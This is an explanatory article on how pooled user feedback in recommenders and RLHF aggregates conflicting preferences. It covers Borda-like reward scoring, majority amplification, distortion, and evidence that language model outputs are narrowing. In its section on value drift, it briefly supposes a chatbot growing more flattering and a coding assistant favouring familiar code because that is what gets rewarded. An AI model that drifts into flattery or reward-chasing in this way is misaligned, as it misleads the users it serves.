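# Learning from pooled user interactions: how shared models can homogenise views and drift in values

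## What does it mean to pool users' interactions into one model, and when does pooling help?

Many online services learn from their users. Video sites log what visitors watch, chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, and code editors record which suggestions programmers accept. The developer combines many people's records and uses them to train one system that serves everyone. Clicks, ratings, edits and comparisons used this way are pooled feedback.

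Pooling helps because no one has seen every film or used every programming library. A model trained on the interactions of millions of people can pass on to each of them something that others found out. But people in the pool disagree, so some procedure, called an aggregation rule, has to turn their conflicting judgements into one collective ranking. The rule may be explicit, as in an election, or hidden in the training method. The system also forms a feedback loop with its users, because its outputs influence what they do next, and what they do next becomes its training data.

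### One interaction in three systems

Recommender systems choose the films, songs, posts or products that a person sees first. Many of them use collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on the recorded behaviour of people with similar histories. Suppose a woman clicks on a documentary about bees. In the simplest design, her click becomes one entry in a large table with a row for each person and a column for each film. The software finds rows that resemble hers, detects that many of those people also watched a film about orchards, and moves that film up her home page. Her click also changes the recommendations of strangers whose rows resemble hers. The table doesn't record why she clicked. She may love bees, or a misleading thumbnail may have caught her eye. It also doesn't record that she would have preferred a film she never saw.

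Commercial platforms record likes, comments, visits to other websites and, in some cases, location data and shopping habits, according to Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett in *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms*. They describe a feedback loop in which data flow from users to the platform and personalised content flows back. Their main point is that data are collective: what a person sees depends heavily on data about other people, and a platform can use those data to infer something she chose to keep private. Personalisation, which means adapting a shared model's behaviour to one user or group, therefore does not take her out of the pool. Her home page may be unlike anyone else's and still consist of patterns the software found in many users' data.

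Chatbots learn less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer shows a person one question with two answers, and the person picks the better one. The basic record contains the question, both answers and the pick, but not the person's reasons. In the simplest version, a strong preference counts the same as a very weak one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Each pick therefore slightly changes how the chatbot answers everyone, perhaps on subjects the person never considered. Because the reward model uses one scale for all users, training it also combines conflicting picks into a single ranking, by a voting rule that nobody openly chose.

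An assistant can also learn from live use, with no separate judging step. Coding assistants propose the next few lines of a program, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept them or keeps typing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns from such limited feedback. The software logs an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without it or the programmer makes some other edit. A good suggestion is therefore logged as a rejection, just as a bad one would be, if it appears while the programmer is on the phone.

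That entry then serves directly as a reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Their company, Cursor, releases a retrained model and gathers the data for the next step within two hours.

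Other companies keep a fuller record. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The data includes suggestions that users accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and thumbs-up ratings. GitHub excludes data from business and enterprise customers, but it expects better performance "for all users". A shared model can therefore serve people whose interactions did not shape it.

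### Why many judgements can beat one

Pooling can reveal patterns that no single user's history shows. For example, comparing thousands of viewing histories can show that people who like bee documentaries tend to like orchards. Pooling can also cancel out errors, which is a much older argument for it.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting between two options, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are independent, so one voter's error doesn't help predict another's. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about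 98%. The group of 101 will typically cast about 61 correct votes, give or take five, so fewer than 51 is rare.

Pooling strengthens whatever tendency the individuals have, so it can also make a wrong answer more likely. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, rarely hold together. Any common cause of the votes makes them dependent, such as a witness whom every juror heard or the heat in the courtroom. One can restore independence by considering a single case with all its shared circumstances fixed. But then competence fails in some cases, because the shared evidence misleads nearly everyone, as when an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security film. In such a case a large jury does worse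 than a single juror.

Their own version of the theorem assumes only that voters tend towards competence, meaning roughly that helpful cases are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better on average under this assumption, but they never become infallible. If the circumstances favour the truth in four cases out of five, a very large jury is right about four times in five, and adding jurors cannot raise that rate.

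Users of a shared system have many influences in common. They see the same film at the top of a list, or the same pair of answers, and paid raters may work from the same written instructions.

### What correlation costs

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. If n people make judgements, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

effective number of independent judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

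Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. When errors have correlation r, everyone shares part of the error, and averaging cannot remove that part. The variance of the average is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the errors were independent. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise.

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of people. At r = 0.1, a hundred people count as about nine independent people, a thousand as about ten, and a million still as about ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. As a rough guide, a thousand judges who are each right 60% of the time would almost always reach a correct majority if their errors were independent, but only about three times in four if their errors correlated at 0.1. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information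 from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for dependent sources in general and finds that they "tend to be remarkably low".

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Using a formula credited to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling, Kohli calculated that the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if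 their errors were independent.

People did better in the same comparison, but across three datasets, ten human labels per item still carried only as much information as four to six independent ones. This estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found that 21 configurations of AI judges counted as about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every one of its members. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model matched or beat the panel. The formula shows that a large pool is not necessarily reliable, but it covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge favours long answers by the same amount, their average will too, however independent the judges are otherwise.

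### Two experiments on lost independence

Correlation can arise just because people see what others chose. Dietrich and Spiekermann report a result from 1989 about voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose again that each voter is right 60% of the time. If each voter has more than one chance in six of copying the leader, a large majority will probably be wrong whenever the leader is wrong, and the crowd adds little to the leader's judgement. A ranking or a chatbot that a whole population consults can have the same effect as the leader.

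Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affects people's own estimates. They ran 12 sessions in Zurich with 12 students each, 144 in total. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. They saw nothing of the others' answers on two questions, the group's average after each round on another two, and everyone's estimates on the remaining two. The researchers paid students only for accuracy, not for conforming.

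When the students saw others' answers, their estimates became much less spread out, but the error of the group as a whole did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues scored its position from 6, when it lay between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lay outside the range, and the score was about one point lower under social influence. The students' confidence rose compared with that of students who saw no one else's answers.

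The study relies on the fact that, when errors are measured as squared distances, the error of a group's average equals the average error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, which has an error of 25. This equals the members' average error of 650 minus a variance of 625. If the two then change their guesses to 103 and 107, the average is still 105 and its error is still 25. Each person is much closer to the truth than before, but the truth now lies outside the range of their guesses. An observer who sees two nearly identical answers also has reason to trust them more than they deserve.

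In Lorenz and colleagues' result, if the variety of estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate. Individuals benefit from borrowing from the crowd, but their borrowing reduces the variety that made the crowd worth consulting. A developer who trains a model on opinions people form after seeing its answers faces the same problem, because the pool may hold thousands of entries but few independent opinions.

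Despite this finding, the group's error did fall slightly, especially among students who saw the average. The researchers attributed this to the skew in the guesses. Students tended to guess too low, and the arithmetic mean they saw was too high, so it pulled them in the right direction. With other questions, the same display could have pulled a group the wrong way. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the finding surprising because, in earlier work, feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate than no feedback. Seeing others' views does not always damage a group's judgement, and arguments may carry information that an average alone lacks.

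Because questions of taste have no correct answers to measure against, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) compared several separate runs of the same market. The study, widely known as the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds with download counts showed the songs in one column, with the most popular at the top.

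In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, whose members chose without seeing the counts. Downloads were also less predictable, in that a song's share of them differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

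The ranked list in the second experiment is a crude recommender. It pools earlier choices to set the order in which songs are displayed, and that order influences later choices. Someone who studied the log of a single world would find broad agreement about which songs were good. They would have to compare it with the other seven worlds to see how much of that agreement was accidental. A real platform has only one history, so its operator cannot make this comparison.

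The study's design limits the conclusions we can draw. Sorting songs by popularity changes both how easy they are to reach and what listeners know about others' taste, so the stronger result combines the two influences. Participants took part only once, and the researchers never tested whether their taste in music had changed.

### Homogenisation and value drift

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs, choices or opinions across a population. Lorenz and colleagues measured such a fall, and the Music Lab found that choices crowded onto fewer songs. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 studies, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) distinguish two levels of diversity that people often confuse. Individual diversity is the variety of what one person consumes or sees, and collective diversity is the variety of what a whole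 population consumes or sees.

The variety each person encounters can rise while the variety across the group falls. Suppose ten listeners each play two artists that no one else plays, so the group hears twenty. If a recommender then leads all ten to the same five artists, each listener hears five instead of two and could truthfully report a broader taste, but the group hears only five instead of twenty. Pappalardo and colleagues also distinguish lower diversity from concentration, the close gathering of people or things, because diversity can fall without concentration. For example, a shop that drops half its range has less variety even if its customers spread themselves evenly over what remains.

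Value drift is a gradual, unchosen change in the values that a model's behaviour expresses or that its users hold. Either can happen without the other, and finding one is not evidence of the other. A coding assistant rewarded when programmers accept its suggestions may come to favour code that looks familiar over code that is easy to maintain, even though the programmers' idea of good code hasn't changed. Researchers can detect drift in a model by asking successive versions the same questions. A model that never changes can also shift its users' values by showing them the same slant every day. Detecting that requires following users over time and comparing them with similar people who did not use the system. When both kinds of drift occur, each can reinforce the other.

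The word "unchosen" in the definition separates drift from deliberate or well-reasoned changes in values. A chatbot drifts if it grows more flattering because raters happened to pick flattering answers, but not if its developer decides after public criticism that it should discuss medical questions more openly. Similarly, a user who hears a strong argument against eating meat, listens to the replies and gives it up has changed their mind for good reasons. A user who ends up with the same view because a feed gradually stopped showing any other has drifted, even if the view is correct. A useful test is whether the person would still stand by the change after learning how it came about. Some cases remain hard, since people acquire many of their tastes and convictions from their surroundings and are content with them.

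On a matter of fact, agreement can be simply an improvement. If a million people stop believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia because a shared model gave them the right answer, their views become less varied only by losing errors. The jury theorem explains how pooling could help to find such answers, but it assumes that one of the options is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the wording of a question can determine whether it has a correct answer. Whether British voters prefer membership of the European Union is a question about their wishes, while whether membership is better for the country seems to be a question of fact. The 2016 referendum used the word "should", and whether there is a fact about what the country should do depends on one's view of ethics. A rater who chooses the "better" of two chatbot answers faces the same ambiguity, and the recorded choice does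 not show whether the rater was correcting a mistake or expressing a taste.

People disagree about assisted dying because they give different weight to personal freedom, the protection of vulnerable patients and often religious duty, so their views don't scatter around a known true value as guesses at a murder count do. If such questions have no true answers, a model that settles on the majority's view drops the minority's view without becoming more accurate. If they do have true answers, a consensus that spread through one shared system is weak evidence for what it affirms, because people did not reach it independently, and fewer people remain who might notice if it is wrong. Convergence on a value can still be progress, as it was when open defences of slavery nearly disappeared. Telling progress from loss requires knowing how people came to agree, which a log of clicks, picks and key presses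 doesn't record.

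## Why does combining preferences into one score favour some views over others?

When raters disagree, the views a chatbot expresses depend on choices that look purely technical, such as which answers the raters compare and how hard the developer trains the chatbot to score well.

### From picks to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea in 1929 to rate tournament players. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that

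chance that a person prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring answer wins.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as likely as possible. Each pick adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The penalty is close to zero if the chosen answer scores far higher, and large if it scores far lower.

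The model suits a tournament in which each player has one level of skill and luck explains the upsets. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey what happens when developers apply the model to people with different values. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They point out that the usual method assumes raters are interchangeable and treats their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

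Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the question of whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A recommends a full ban, B a ban at weekends and C no ban. From best to worst, 55 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. So A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while everyone prefers B to C.

No set of scores can reproduce all three results. B always beats C and A narrowly beats B, so both A and B should score far above C, but A beats C only 55% of the time. If we fit the model with A's score set at 0, B gets about 0.53 and C about −0.99. These scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

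### Why the compromise wins

In the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its real one, so its errors against different rivals cancel out. If the predicted average were too low, raising the answer's score would reduce the total penalty, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. The fitted model gives B a 63% chance of beating A and an 82% chance of beating C. The real figures are 45% and 100%, and both pairs average 72.5%.

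An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank answers by their real average win rates. An answer's average win rate, called its Borda score, is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Here the Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. Bradley-Terry training is proven to rank answers this way if comparisons are unlimited and each answer's score can move freely.

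B wins although 55 people would rather have A. Nobody ranks B last, whereas 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong but narrower support, and report the classic criticism that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies this to chatbots and suggests that models can come to feel like "the safe average" because of how training combines labels, not only because developers deliberately trained them to be cautious.

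Whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, call it counterintuitive that red wins in a similar example where three of five people like blue best. But a town council might reasonably choose the weekend ban, which everyone can live with. C's effect on the result is harder to defend. No one puts C first, but if the raters had never seen it, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45. Whoever chooses the options to compare can therefore influence the outcome without changing anyone's preferences.

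### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's pick. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority labels as noise. In the example, the cleaned data would look as if everyone preferred A to B, A to C and B to C. A's average win rate becomes 1, B's 0.5 and C's 0, so the reward model ranks A first.

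This is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The people, their opinions and the training formula have not changed, but a step that an engineer might regard as tidying the data has replaced the compromise with an answer that 45 people like least. Neither result is neutral, and the developer may not know that they have chosen between two voting rules.

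Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice when theorists have shown that it can violate almost every basic principle of majority rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many datasets are labelled this way, but the majority for each pair is then one person's pick, and a randomly chosen person in the example would pick B over A 45% of the time. A reward model also learns from similar questions that other people labelled, which brings back some of the averaging behind the Borda result.

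### The effect of duplicates

To collect comparisons, a developer usually samples several answers from a language model. Such a model often produces the same few answers in many different wordings. Suppose the pool holds nine near-identical versions of A, together with B and C, and that people choose between two versions of A at random. The Borda scores become:

- each version of A: (8 × 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.55) / 10 = 0.510
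- B: (9 × 0.45 + 1) / 10 = 0.505

A overtakes B, though nobody has changed their opinion. With eight versions of A, the two would tie.

Adding copies of A lowered A's own score from 0.55 to 0.510, but B's score fell much further. B had led because it easily beat C, and only one in ten of B's rivals is now C. Copying an answer does not always help it, since nine versions of B would also have made A win, by 0.55 to 0.545.

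*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes that adding a near-copy of an answer should barely change the scores of the answers already in the pool, and proves that standard reward training doesn't meet this requirement. Its alternative method gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. The weighted method needs a measure of how similar two answers are, so someone still has to decide which differences matter. "Ban cars" and "ban cars except for disabled drivers" are close in wording, but a disabled driver wouldn't regard them as duplicates.

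### How a small lead becomes nearly every output

How often users see each view depends on the second step of RLHF, in which the developer trains the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score to limit how far the chatbot moves from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this step. The penalty is a weight b multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A smaller b lets the chatbot move further. Some papers write β for b and others write β for 1/b, so a "large β" can mean either a strong penalty or a weak one.

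With only two possible answers, y and z, the result takes a few lines to derive. Moving a little probability from z to y gains reward in proportion to r(y) − r(z). It also adds to the penalty, in proportion to b × ln(new odds / reference odds), where the odds are those of producing y instead of z. Training has reached its best point when the gain and the cost are equal:

r(y) − r(z) = b × ln(new odds / reference odds).

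If a share p of people prefer y, the Bradley-Terry scores differ by ln(p / (1 − p)). Substituting this and rearranging gives

new odds = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent formula and report that developers typically set b between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, training raises the odds among people to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often a fully trained model would give the more popular of two answers if the reference model gave both equally often.

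| Share of people who prefer the answer | Share of outputs, b = 1 | Share of outputs, b = 0.1 | Share of outputs, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

This is majority amplification, in which a majority view gets a larger share of the outputs than its share of the people. The outputs match the population only at b = 1. Slocum and colleagues expect ordinary training to make a model use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people hardly care which it uses. The formula supports this more strongly at smaller b, since a 51% preference becomes 98% of outputs at b = 0.01 but only 60% at b = 0.1. An exactly even split leaves the reference odds unchanged. Slocum and colleagues propose a method, Soft Preference Learning, that controls variety separately from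 the pull of the reference model.

With three or more answers, the view with the highest score becomes more common, and it may not be the majority's favourite. In the example about cars, reward training scores B, the compromise, 0.53 points above A. If b is 0.1 and the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the later step raises the odds of B over A to e^5.3, or about 200 to 1. The chatbot would then recommend a weekend ban 99.5% of the time, even though most people in the population prefer a full ban.

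The reference model can also outweigh the raters' preferences. Suppose it gives the less popular of two answers nine times as often as the other. With b at 0.1, the answer that 55% of people prefer would still make up only about 45% of the trained model's outputs. A chatbot's earlier training therefore affects which views persist in its answers.

### When disagreement is only noise

Amplification is useful if raters disagree because some of them make mistakes. Suppose a question has one correct answer and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. A model that matched the raters would be wrong 20% of the time. At b = 0.1 it would almost never be wrong, for much the same reason that a large jury is more likely to be right than a single juror in Condorcet's theorem.

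Slocum and colleagues accept this defence. They trained their models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons in which raters disagreed 37% of the time. They report that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. Their method worked best at a setting between ordinary training and full proportionality. When they pushed further towards variety, answer quality began to fall, and they suggest noise in the data as one reason.

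However, a disagreement rate alone cannot establish how much of the disagreement is noise. Two raters would disagree 37% of the time if each recognised the better answer in about 75% of cases, but also if a quarter of the population sincerely preferred the other answer in every pair. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help to separate the two explanations, because convictions mostly stay the same while mistakes vary.

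Even then, a training run normally applies one value of b to every question, so a setting that corrects raters' arithmetic slips will also nearly remove a 40% minority's view on assisted dying. It also does not correct mistakes that most raters share. If 60% of raters fall for the same confident error, that error appears in 98% of outputs at b = 0.1.

### Strength of feeling

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much benefit users lose when training counts strong and weak preferences alike. They define distortion as the highest average benefit any model could give users, divided by the average benefit the trained model gives them. Distortion is 1 when nothing is lost and rises to 3 when users get, on average, a third of the possible benefit.

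They assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and usually, but not always, picks the one that benefits them more. A number s describes how reliably people make that choice. At s = 5, someone choosing between benefits of 1 and 0 picks the better answer 99% of the time, while someone choosing between 0.1 and 0 does so only 62% of the time.

Their central example uses a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer X and nothing from answer Y, perhaps because X explains a rare illness they have. The other 80% get 0.1 from Y and nothing from X. At s = 5, the picks split almost exactly in half, but the average benefit is 0.20 for X and 0.08 for Y. The developer can't tell from the picks, even from millions of them, that X is two and a half times as valuable.

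Gölz and colleagues show that if each person makes one comparison, no aggregation rule can guarantee a distortion much below s/2. Nash learning, which uses pairwise win rates instead of a reward model, achieves this limit. RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the reference model always picks the Borda winner, and its worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large. Adding this penalty can make the worst-case distortion grow exponentially with s.

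The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers raters see and those the chatbot can produce. Suppose raters mostly compare answers X and Y with a third answer, Z, which the reference model almost never gives. Training then fits the scores to the comparisons with Z and may rank X and Y in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the chatbot from producing much Z, so it has to choose between X and Y using those scores.

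How often this happens in practice is disputed. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Haghtalab, an author of both papers) reanalyse the problem for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. They find that RLHF can come close to the best average usefulness if the compared answers follow the same distribution as the model's own outputs before RLHF. When the distributions differ, the paper describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". A developer who gathers fresh comparisons of the current model's answers should therefore face less risk than one who reuses old comparisons of another model's answers. However, a model can serve the average user well while almost never expressing a minority's view.

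### Answers that people would also accept

A forced choice also does not record whether the rejected answer was acceptable. Suppose everyone finds two answers acceptable, and 60% slightly prefer the first. The picks would be the same if the other 40% found the first answer offensive. At b = 0.1, the second answer falls to about 2% of outputs, although nobody objected to it.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often people accept more than one answer. They recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and age bands and wrote questions on topics drawn from Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each question with three answers from different language models and marked each answer as acceptable or not. After filtering, the data covered 20 participants and 107 questions.

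In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three participants. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

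The 79% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they rated, and if those acceptances had fallen at random, about 80% of questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore mainly reflects that participants were willing to accept most answers, and doesn't show that they agreed on particular ones. A stricter count gives slightly more evidence of agreement, since 21.5% of questions had at least two answers that all three participants accepted, against about 18% expected by chance.

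The study also did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a score, and equally popular answers get equal scores. Acceptable answers disappear mainly in the later training step, when an answer with a slight lead comes to make up nearly all the outputs. The study's evidence is more secure that raters usually accept several answers when allowed to, while a format that makes them choose one records a winner every time.

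### When the reward model has to generalise

The Borda theorem applies when each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, because it must also score answers that nobody has judged. Changing the parameters to raise one score therefore changes others too. As a result, the model can violate even unanimity, the requirement that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. The Borda rule always satisfies unanimity, because if everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to a third answer also prefers y to it, so y has the higher average win rate.

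Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, first proved that the guarantee can fail for linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using an example with one judge and three answers. In a numerical version of their example, the features are detail and courtesy, and the judge's own score for an answer is half its detail plus its courtesy.

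| Answer | Detail | Courtesy | Judge's score | Approximate fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The judge prefers P to R and R to Q. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two feature weights must add up to 1, so giving one feature more weight leaves less for the other. Two of the three comparisons involve P, which differs from the other answers mainly in detail, and by a wide margin. The third, between R and Q, involves a tiny difference. The best overall fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail and ranks R below Q, even though the only judge prefers R.

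A real reward model may have no explicit budget limiting its scores, but disagreement between judges can create one. When some people prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, training heavily penalises a large gap between the two scores because it contradicts one group's preferences. Disagreements therefore limit the scores, and within that limit, comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences between answers have the most influence. A point everyone agrees on can receive little weight because it seldom comes up or because the answers differ on it only slightly.

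A more flexible reward model does not entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. They restore unanimity for linear models, under further assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and are equally wide. Even then, the model can violate majority preferences.

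These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) counted failures on real rankings from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers combined 500 groups at a time and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to 768 text features. The model reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.7% of the pairs on which only a majority did.

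Another method, which penalises the linear model for each comparison it gets wrong, cut these figures to 0.4% and 1.7% with the same features. So the features could represent almost all of these preferences, and most of the reversals came from how Bradley-Terry training weighted the comparisons. The test covered only the rankings used for fitting, so it does not show how either method would do on new statements. Full-scale reward models also usually adjust their features during training, whereas the features here were fixed.

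Other differences between elections and chatbots limit what theorems about voting can establish for chatbots. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that such differences affect how we should read the classic results. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give endlessly many answers. Halpern and colleagues note that a small group of raters sees only a sparse sample of these answers. The reward model has to extend those raters' judgements to new answers, questions and users, and each step can introduce errors.

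The sharpening formula gives the end point of a training run that fully succeeds. A run that stops early, or a network that cannot represent the ideal probabilities, will fall short of 99.9999%. Real answers also differ in more than the view they express. If an answer defending the minority's position is clearer or better supported, some of the majority may pick it and raise its score. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size, which has to be measured from what trained models produce.

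## Do language models give narrower answers, and is pooled feedback the cause?

Current language models offer a narrower range of claims than a web search, and models from different developers often give similar answers. Training on preferences contributes to this, but researchers have not yet separated the effect of pooling many people's judgements from the effects of other training steps. Imitating text written by other models can narrow answers even more.

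### Counting distinct claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which the University of Copenhagen publicised in September 2026, compared 27 language models with Google search. The researchers asked the models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Falklands War, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They used a language model to split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, then grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

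Their measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, takes account of how common each claim is. If p is the share of all claims that fall into a group, then

diversity = exp(−sum of p × ln p over all groups).

A set of ten equally common claims scores 10. If one claim makes up 91% of the total and nine others make up 1% each, the score is about 1.6. Large samples contain more rare claims, so the researchers also trimmed the samples to make them comparable.

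Search scored 3,110 on average and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. The university's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives the second figure as 18.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample contained at most 40 pages per topic and captured less of what was available.

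The same study found that models' answers had become more varied over three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains in a single generation. Models that consulted web pages before answering scored about 1,600 on average, compared with 940 for models that did not. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

These scores measure collective diversity. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so one person may still see more claims in a chatbot's answer than on the single page they would otherwise have opened. The measure also counts false claims, so a model could score higher by making more mistakes. Because all the models had already been trained to follow instructions, the comparison can't show which part of their training narrowed their answers.

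### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Answers that mean nearly the same thing have a similarity close to 1.

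When a model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues write that the causes remain unclear, and suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from each other's models.

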